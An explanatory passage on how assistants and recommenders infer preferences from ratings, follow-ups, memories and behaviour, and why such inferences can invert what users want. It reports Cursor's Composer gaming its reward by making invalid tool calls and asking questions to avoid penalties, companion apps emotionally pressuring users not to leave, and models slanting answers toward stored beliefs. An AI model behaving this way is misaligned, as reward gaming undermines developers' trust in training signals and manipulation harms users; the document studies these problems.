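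Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and picked the ones that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the reward model had favoured the risky answers, picking from more candidates should have made them more common, but it made little difference in either direction. Selecting answers with this reward model therefore didn't reproduce the apparent bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't reduce the risky behaviour either.

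### Whether developers still train on ratings

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said in its first post that it would change how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in its second post it still described them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether its current models learn from a reward based on these ratings, or how it measures long-term satisfaction.

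Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback is still central to training assistants, alongside artificial examples based on written principles. But human feedback includes paid raters' judgements, so this doesn't show that developers still train on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They raise this possibility as a concern but don't report that Anthropic does it.

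The evidence that developers use feedback to test models is clearer. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, it reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI used the flags only to choose which conversations to examine, then measured whether the new answers were accurate. A mistaken flag would waste testers' time, but it wouldn't train the model against a correct answer.

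## Retries, farewells and remembered details in assistants

Most people never press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but everyone who uses an assistant leaves other signals. They send another message, rephrase a question, request a new answer, accept an edit to their code or keep talking for an hour. The table shows how a developer might naturally interpret each signal, and when the user would mean the opposite.

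| Signal | Natural interpretation | When it means the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Another message | The user is interested | The last answer failed, or she is trying to leave |
| Rephrased request | The last answer was bad | She liked it and wants a variation |
| Regenerated answer | The first answer was bad | She liked it and wants a second to choose from |
| Accepted edit | The edit was good | She hasn't noticed the bug yet |
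| Long conversation | She is enjoying it or getting a lot done | She is stuck, or the assistant makes it hard to stop |

A hundred messages may be a sign of enjoyment in a companion app, but not when they are about a printer that won't connect. People may also press the same button for different reasons. According to Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), users of Google's assistant, Gemini, can regenerate an answer without personalization. Someone who does this may only want to remove a remark about her holiday photos.

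### Follow-up messages as feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines 109 real conversations with chatbots and sorts each user message after the first into praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. Feedback made up more than half of the messages later in conversations, and it was mostly negative. A developer who counted every further message as a sign of satisfaction would therefore often be wrong. An earlier study cited in the paper measured satisfaction by the length of people's replies, but people also write long replies to explain what went wrong.

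Treating follow-ups as complaints can also be wrong. The researchers give the example of a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot, which they take to mean that the first answer fell short. But she may have liked the plot and thought of the label only when she saw it. Training the assistant to avoid such plots would then invert her preference.

Even people who read the whole conversation don't always agree on what a message means. Two of the researchers had a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label messages automatically, did much worse. On full conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

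The researchers then trained two small models on such feedback. Encouraging answers that people praised and discouraging ones they criticised left one model's score on a test of short questions unchanged at 6.09 and lowered its score on a harder test from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers, either with or without the user's complaint, and trained models on the rewrites. With data from one of the two collections, including the complaint raised the same model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on the harder test from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason is that users already state clearly what they want in the harder questions, and a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

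Many complaints also reflect one user's preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint helps the assistant answer that user, but it doesn't show that the recipe was a bad answer for everyone else. They had a model judge which complaints should apply to anyone asking the same question, and it found that only 47.9% should. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86.1% of them.

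Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are nevertheless more useful than they look. They asked two models to improve criticised answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. But another AI model, used as a judge to compare the two versions, often did not prefer the one that fixed the problem. When only the version written with the complaint fixed it, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on this judge could conclude that using complaints made the answers worse.

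The figures for real conversations are uncertain because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether an answer had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24). The check was much more reliable on answers the researchers had deliberately damaged, with known errors (0.81). In that test, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one, so it still missed many genuine corrections, though less often than in real conversations.

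### Cursor's training on live users

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for obvious faults and releases the result, all in about five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit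 stays is a better signal than whether someone accepts it, because people can accept an edit and remove it ten minutes later. However, an edit that stays because nobody has found its bug still counts as a success.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards, one of which involved invalid tool calls. It has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally threw out training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

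In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, but a simple one shows the problem. Suppose the model gains 1 point for an edit the user keeps, loses 1 point for an edit she rejects, and gets 0 for a question. An edit with a 70% chance of being kept averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so the model makes it. An edit with a 40% chance averages −0.2, so the model asks a question instead. But if a good edit saves the user ten minutes and a bad one takes ten seconds to reject, she would want the model to try the second edit too.

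Jackson and colleagues report that this would have made Composer's rate of editing fall steeply if left alone. They noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

It is less clear that users wanted the opposite. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and some users surely preferred a question to a bad edit. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) describes the model as having become annoying to users, but Cursor's account reports no complaints or survey. Cursor also correctly interpreted the rejected edits as a sign that people didn't want them. The mistake was to treat an edit the model never made as harmless. If most people who got a question would rather have had an attempt, the training moved Composer away from what they wanted, but the main evidence for that is Cursor's own judgement that editing should not fall so far.

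### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many of these apps earn more the longer people talk. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, users said farewell in between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations.

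The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional pressure to stay, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or pretending to physically hold them back.

| App | Replies that put pressure on the user |
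|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. The researchers had expected Flourish, a mental well-being app run as a public benefit corporation, to behave differently.

To find out whether the pressure works, they had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

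| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. Participants rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain why all five messages got people to write more. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The promise worked equally well after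 five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight in the evening. Others wrote things like "weirdo..." or "You can't stop me". Counting these replies as engagement would reward the app for ignoring users' requests to leave.

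The experiment is strong evidence that the replies caused people to stay. The evidence about emotions is weaker because it depends on how people rated their feelings afterwards. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the extra minute may have inconvenienced them less than it would someone who had to leave.

A person who stays to ask what the "one more thing" is wants to leave but also, at least for a moment, wants to know, so staying isn't quite the opposite of what they want. Someone who writes back only to object has no such conflict. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The reply in which the app pretended to grab the user raised the average from 46 to 74 out of 100, but the "one more thing" reply made no significant difference. A company could therefore use the "one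 more thing" reply, which held people longest, without much fear of losing them.

The study doesn't show that any app learned this behaviour from its users. A company might have trained its model on time spent or written the behaviour into the model's instructions. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have made them clingy on purpose. But if a company did train its model on time spent, the training would have rewarded such replies whether or not anyone enjoyed them.

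### How one question becomes a lasting interest

Many assistants now keep a memory of each user, so she doesn't have to repeat in every conversation that she is a vegetarian or has two children. A mistake in this memory can last much longer than a mistake about a single message.

A remembered detail begins with extraction, when the assistant picks out something to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something, judging by words such as "remember" and "save". In one case, a person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a sensible guess, but the person might have been making a playlist for a brother's birthday.

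Most of the memories were more accurate than this. When GPT-4o compared them with each user's history, it rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

Next, the assistant stores a short sentence and usually loses the circumstances, such as the brother's birthday. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into permanent traits. Someone who asked about a bad week of sleep could be recorded as an insomniac.

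Stored facts also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system that combines information from many conversations in the background, partly to deal with stale and incorrect memories. In OpenAI's example, a memory that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday has to change once Saturday has passed.

The next step is retrieval. In the simplest design, the assistant gives the model every saved sentence at the start of each conversation. Other systems search for memories related to the user's question, but the search can return something even when nothing is relevant. Finally, the model uses the retrieved memories in its response. If the person who asked about Nirvana asks for dinner party music a year later, the model receives "User likes Nirvana" just before the request and may suggest grunge.

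A music app would have recorded the same question as one search among thousands of songs, and its influence would have faded. But if an assistant stores the sentence in memory, it can still affect the assistant's answers as much after a year as on the first day.

### Remembered details in the wrong place

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested what assistants do with memories that are accurate but unwelcome. It gave models the preferences of invented users, such as a liking for jokes, emojis or the nickname "Rambo", and asked them to write formal messages for these users to recipients such as tax officials and landlords' screening companies. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message.

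The table shows how often four models from late 2025 applied preferences they should have left out. The last column shows how often they still applied suitable preferences after being told to be selective.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | After an instruction to be selective | Suitable preferences applied after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 85% |
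| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% |

Yoon and colleagues stress that the instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, but it removed most of Gemini's and Claude's mistakes while reducing suitable uses by only three or four percentage points. These models could evidently distinguish a joke from a loan application, but by default they followed a user's preference as if it were an order.

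*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found high failure rates in two other situations. In the first, a model failed if it let a memory from one part of a user's life affect an answer about another, such as by using her schooling to shape advice about her health. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and individual models ranged from 4% to 91%. In the second, the model had a user's belief stored in memory and failed if it slanted its answer to a neutral factual question towards that belief. The median failure rate was about 97%.

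The researchers used a search program to find cases that provoked failures, so these rates don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. They also gave each model three attempts per case and counted the case as a failure if any attempt was bad. Under that rule, a model that fails 22% of independent attempts would fail 53% of cases.

Showing the model fewer memories reduces some failures but increases others. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only the memories most similar to the question, the strictest setting eliminated misplaced memories and cut failures involving beliefs from 88% to 14%. But the assistants then failed to use helpful memories properly 97% of the time, up from 20%.

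*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 test questions. Adding memory lowered their scores for avoiding irrelevant, repetitive or flattering answers by 26.2% to 61.1%. The models also gave more than twice as much attention to memories as to the question, even after adjusting for length. Attention shows roughly how much each part of the text influences the next word.

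In most of these failures, the assistant inferred the preference correctly but applied it in the wrong situation. Someone who enjoys jokes in a chat still enjoys them after a loan application goes badly, but she doesn't want them from the assistant at that moment.

### Preferences that memory reversed

Few documented cases show an assistant remembering a dislike as a liking, or the reverse. The clearest published examples come from Google, which in January 2026 began letting Gemini draw on people's email, photos and other data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists errors Google already knew about. Gemini might see a receipt for heavy metal tickets and suggest more concerts, although the user had bought the tickets as a present for her brother. It might also recommend the sequel to a book she had returned the day after buying it.

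Woodward's example is a man who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he goes only because he loves his son. Each Saturday he goes adds more photos, which make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

In one case on Google's list, a user says, "I don't usually eat steak," and gets a steakhouse suggestion a week later. Venkatachary says that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, often when a request is ambiguous. When asked about dinner, for example, Gemini might retrieve an old steakhouse booking but not the correction. The suggestion would then result from missing the user's statement rather than interpreting it as a request for steak.

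These are short illustrations, without dates or counts. They show that Google expects such errors, not how many people have met them.

Mistakes in an assistant's memory are easier to find than mistakes in a feed. Facebook's superhiders had no way to see that hiding a cousin's baby photo counted against similar posts. ChatGPT now writes a summary of what it remembers, which users can read and correct, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Users still have to check the summary to find and delete a mistaken entry such as "User likes Nirvana".

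## Why behaviour alone cannot show the direction of a preference

More photos wouldn't correct Gemini's mistake about the man at the golf course, because he would go every Saturday whether he loves golf or loves his son. A system that records only his behaviour has to choose between these explanations on some other basis, usually an assumption its designers made before they had any data.

### The exponential choice rule

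Most methods for inferring preferences use a reward function, R, which gives each option a number for how much the person wants it. They assume that people usually choose options with high rewards, but not always. The standard formula is

P(*a*) = exp(β × R(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × R(*b*))

P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, and exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The sum covers every option *b* in the choice set, meaning all the options the person is choosing among, including *a*. β measures how closely choices follow wants.

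Suppose a woman gives a history podcast a reward of 2 and a football podcast a reward of 1. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she picks history 73% of the time, and if β is 5, she picks it 99% of the time.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how two fields arrived at this rule. Economists use it to estimate what consumers want, and computer scientists use it in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour so that a machine can pursue it. Economists usually explain the apparent randomness in people's choices by supposing that people respond to things the observer can't see. Many computer scientists instead build the randomness into the way people choose, which leads to the same formula.

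Dividing the probability of one option by that of another and taking the natural logarithm gives

log(P(*a*) / P(*b*)) = β × (R(*a*) − R(*b*))

Behaviour shows only the differences between rewards, multiplied by β. With two options and β = 1, the choice formula is the one developers use to train reward models on pairs of answers.

### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

Changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves every probability the same, because (−β) × (−R(*a*)) = β × R(*a*). So someone who tends to choose what she wants, described by (β, R), behaves identically to someone with the opposite wants who tends to choose what she doesn't want, described by (−β, −R).

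For the podcast listener, both explanations predict about 731 history podcasts in 1,000 choices. A system that starts with even odds on the two will still have even odds after the thousandth choice. But it has to recommend something, and the highest-reward option is history under one explanation and football under the other.

Accurate predictions of behaviour can't show the direction of a preference, because the wrong preferences can produce the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is acceptable for a system that only imitates someone, but not for one that is supposed to give people what they want.

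β describes the link between what a person wants and one kind of recorded action. That link can be reversed, making β negative, even in a sensible person, such as a Facebook superhider who hid mainly the posts she enjoyed.

The size of β matters much less than its sign. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, if someone chooses more randomly than the observer assumes, her rewards all look smaller by the same factor, and if she chooses less randomly, they all look larger. The observer misjudges how strongly she wants things but still ranks them correctly.

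### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

β is a crude summary of how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, replace it with a "planner", *p*, which can be any rule that takes a reward function and produces behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. If π stands for what the person does in every possible situation, an explanation of the person is a pair (*p*, R) for which

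*p*(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

Their first result is that every reward function fits the observed behaviour π, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Someone who eats toast every morning might want toast, hate it or want something unrelated, if her planner makes her eat toast regardless of what she wants.

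The natural response is to reject such contrived planners and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They find that three of the simplest explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and always does what she wants.
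- She hates exactly what she does at every moment, and always does what she hates.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes realistic explanations longer, but they don't prove it.

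Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on that argument. For any planner *p*, they define an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative:

(−*p*)(R) = *p*(−R)

Giving the opposite planner the opposite reward function then produces the original behaviour:

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π

A program for the opposite pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the original. Choosing the simpler program therefore can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the reverse.

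The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the correct explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three useless explanations but not the opposite pair, which divides its complexity in the same way as the original.

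Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of three kings and two tens. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

A poker player who stays in a hand against Bob may want to win money and think her cards are almost certainly better. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having inferred from his confidence that he holds the only two cards that beat hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she acts rationally on either. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only because we would assume that she then understands what her choice will do.

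### Two buttons with their effects swapped

A false belief can have the same effect as a negative β. Suppose a recipe app has two unlabelled icons, a plus that brings more recipes like the one on the screen and an arrow that brings fewer. A woman wants more pasta recipes, but she has the two icons mixed up.

Let *d* be how much more she wants an increase in pasta recipes than a decrease:

*d* = R(more) − R(fewer)

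If she knew what the icons did, the exponential rule would give

log(P(plus) / P(arrow)) = β*d*

She chooses by what she believes will happen, however, so she treats the plus as "fewer" and the arrow as "more":

log(P(plus) / P(arrow)) = −β*d*

An observer who assumes that she understands the icons looks for the value *d̂* that would explain her presses under the first formula. Setting β*d̂* = −β*d* gives

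*d̂* = −*d*

The observer infers the right strength of preference but the opposite direction. If β is 1 and *d* is 2, she presses the arrow 88% of the time. If the observer starts with even odds between *d* = 2 and *d* = −2, then after nine arrow presses and one plus press, it puts the odds that she wants fewer pasta recipes at almost nine million to one.

She may also be unsure which icon does what. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that the effects are the reverse of what they really are, the expected benefit of pressing the plus instead of the arrow is (1 − *q*)*d* − *qd*, and the observer infers

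*d̂* = (1 − 2*q*)*d*

| Her probability that the effects are reversed (*q*) | Presses on the plus | Inferred preference (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 27% | −1 |
| 1 | 12% | −2 |

Mild confusion only makes her preference look weaker. The sign changes when she finds the wrong reading more likely than the right one.

She might discover her mistake when the pasta recipes disappear. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even earlier methods that allow for human error assume that the way people act doesn't change. It tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. If she pressed the wrong icon for a month and the right one for the next, a method that pooled both months would infer that she didn't care about pasta.

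Evans and colleagues describe a man who walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. An observer who assumes he knew the shop was closed infers that he wanted to eat at the café. But if he thought the shop was open, the most likely explanation for his route is that he wanted noodles and settled for the café. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain a path like this, one common explanation was a mistaken belief about the noodle shop.

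### Options the person didn't have

An observer can also be wrong about what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive packet and buys it. The robot assumes he compared both, and infers that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

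His choice is no evidence of which packet he prefers, because when the choice set has only one option, the exponential rule gives that option a probability of 1 whatever its reward.

The error is worst when the person chooses the least attractive option in the set the observer assumes. Suppose a passenger on a plane gives dramas a reward of 3, comedies 2, westerns 1 and horror films 0. Because of a fault, her screen offers only a western and a horror film, and she picks the western. The table compares her true rewards with their exact opposites, assuming even prior odds and β = 1.

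| Films the airline assumes she could choose | Chance of a western under her true rewards | Chance under the opposite rewards | Estimated chance that her true rewards are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, horror (correct) | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Drama, comedy, western, horror | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| Drama, comedy, western | 9% | 67% | 12% |

In the last row, she appears to have turned down two films and chosen the one she should have liked least. In the second row, the airline also infers that she rejected the drama and the comedy, but its error is smaller because it correctly counts the horror film as rejected too.

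Freedman and colleagues tested this difference in simulations. A simulated person chose the best route available across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's preferences from that route. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by planning with the wrong choice set instead of the right one.

In both of the classes below, the robot thought the person could have taken a better route than any that was really available.

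| Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret | Median regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the person's real options, plus others | 0.23 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Some of the person's real options, plus others | 2.06 | 0 | 24.73 |

If the robot considers everything the person could have done, and those options differ in value, at least one must be worse than the person's choice. If the robot leaves out some real options, the person's choice can be the worst of those it considers. In one example, the person took the better of two bad routes, but every alternative the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

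The medians were zero, so the error often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean comes from a few disastrous cases among 24, and the researchers mostly generated the choice sets at random, so the averages don't show how often this happens with real people. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, because the shopper saw only one packet and so rejected nothing.

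The friends who pressed "like" under Eric Meyer's photo had a similarly small choice set, with only one button in it.

### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

Temptation can lead people to choose something other than what they want, even when they know all the facts and all their options. Because Evans and colleagues' model accounted for temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that an agent preferred the café, although the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice as often.

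The model divides a reward *t* steps in the future by 1 + *kt*, where *k* measures impatience. Each restaurant can give one reward on arrival and another a step later. The table uses invented rewards and *k* = 1. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five.

| | On arrival | One step later | Total | Value at the start | Value at the doughnut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
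| Doughnut shop | 10 | −8 | 2 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Café | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The café is better overall and looks better at the start, but at the doughnut shop's door the doughnut looks much better. An agent that doesn't foresee this change sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts, while one that does may take a longer route to avoid the door.

The agent took such a detour on the day it ate at the café. The detour is hard to explain if the agent simply likes doughnuts, so it is stronger evidence than one meal out of three would suggest. It would not appear in a log of meals alone.

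The evidence that this inference is sensible is fairly weak. Evans and colleagues showed the three journeys to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so that could easily be an even split. The model's 0.59 also depends on the prior probability assigned to random behaviour, and rises if that probability is lower.

### Are people rational enough?

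People usually know what they want and act accordingly, so these examples might seem to have little practical importance. Methods that assume people behave this way have worked well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that one correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes, and that another improved the quality of routes in Google Maps by 16% to 24%.

Drivers want to reach their destinations, so the direction of their main preference is hardly in doubt. It is much less clear whether someone who replies to a post wants more posts like it.

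People can be perfectly rational and still produce an inversion. The woman with the recipe app, the passenger and the shopper all made the best choice they could, given what they knew. More rationality can make the inversion worse. If the woman's β rose from 1 to 3, she would press the wrong icon 99.8% of the time instead of 88%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan make a better case for optimism in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They prove that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the user model. Improving the model would then reliably improve the inference. The main condition is roughly that people respond steadily to rewards, so an option that becomes less appealing as a reward grows doesn't become more appealing again as the reward grows further.

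They tested this in simulations and with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

This is good evidence that small mistakes about how people behave often do little harm. It isn't evidence about inversions, because none could occur in these tests. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was where the player wanted to land, not whether the player wanted to land or crash. In the simpler grid tests, the unknown was the size of the reward for reaching the goal, which the researchers had fixed as positive.

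The guarantee also depends on how well the model predicts people's behaviour given their true rewards. Given the true reward of the woman with the recipe app, the model predicts that she will press the plus 88% of the time, but she presses it only 12% of the time. The app's designers don't know her true reward, and once they have inferred the opposite one, their model perfectly predicts how often she presses the plus.

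Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and compared what different observers inferred about their preferences. The standard assumption, that people are rational apart from random errors, could lead to worse results than keeping the initial guess.

When the observer had the right model of the bias, however, biased people could reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. In one example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, which reveals her preference. Knowing the type of bias helped even when the observer was wrong about its strength. These results come from simulations, partly because the researchers would have had no independent way to know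 real people's true rewards.

### How wrong a user model can be

Two slightly different user models may lead to very different conclusions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the user model is slightly wrong. They criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing reward functions by the ordinary distance between their numbers. By that measure, a reward function that assigns 0.01 to tea and −0.01 to coffee is very close to one that assigns −0.01 to tea and 0.01 to coffee, even though the two rank the drinks in opposite orders.

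Skalse and Abate use a distance that is 0 if two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and 1 if they are complete opposites. They report or prove the following for widely used models, including the exponential rule:

| What the observer gets wrong | What can happen to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How randomly the person chooses (the size of β) | No error in the ranking |
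| How much the person values the future, by any amount | An error of about 0.5 or more |
| What the person's actions lead to, by any amount | An error of about 0.5 or more |
| The behaviour itself, by a tiny amount | An error close to 1 |

The last row is easiest to understand through the example of someone whose choices barely reveal her preference. If β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)) is 0.02, she chooses tea 50.5% of the time, and if it is −0.02, 49.5%. An observer who misjudges how often she chooses tea by one percentage point can therefore infer the opposite of her preference.

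If she hardly cares which drink she gets, the reversal does her very little harm, and the distance exaggerates that harm because it ignores how strong preferences are. But her choices would look the same if she cared a lot and β was very small, for example because the two buttons on the machine were hard to tell apart, and then the reversal would matter.

These worst cases show that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a correct inference, not that most inferences are wrong. Skalse and Abate say that restricting which reward functions the observer considers might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward function is still included.

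*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies people who don't notice everything around them, using a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. To test a standard method, the researchers let it explain the behaviour with an unknown bonus for driving over ice. A method that assumes a driver sees everything may infer that she likes ice when she hit it only because she didn't notice it.

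*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more reassuring result for people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. The inferred reward then works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour. But this result assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the behaviour, so it would cover someone who slightly overvalues pasta recipes but not someone who has the two icons the wrong way round.

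### What observers assume

Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting unknowns. In a small model with ten situations and two actions in each, a complete record of behaviour supplies ten numbers, one probability for each situation. By their formula, the person's rewards, beliefs and patience together contain 211 unknowns. Many combinations of these therefore fit the record exactly, and more data would only make the estimates of the ten probabilities more precise.

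People who use the exponential rule usually assume that β is positive, which removes the sign symmetry. Economists also commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what their actions will lead to are correct. The second assumption is the one that failed for the recipe app. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption and note that newer methods still rely on it, even though they never model beliefs explicitly.

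Observers may also fix the value of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction online, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and measured everything else against it. That is reasonable if readers have other things to do. But for a commuter whose only alternative is to stare out of a train window, this assumption would make a dull story look better than it is, even though the model would still fit her reading perfectly.

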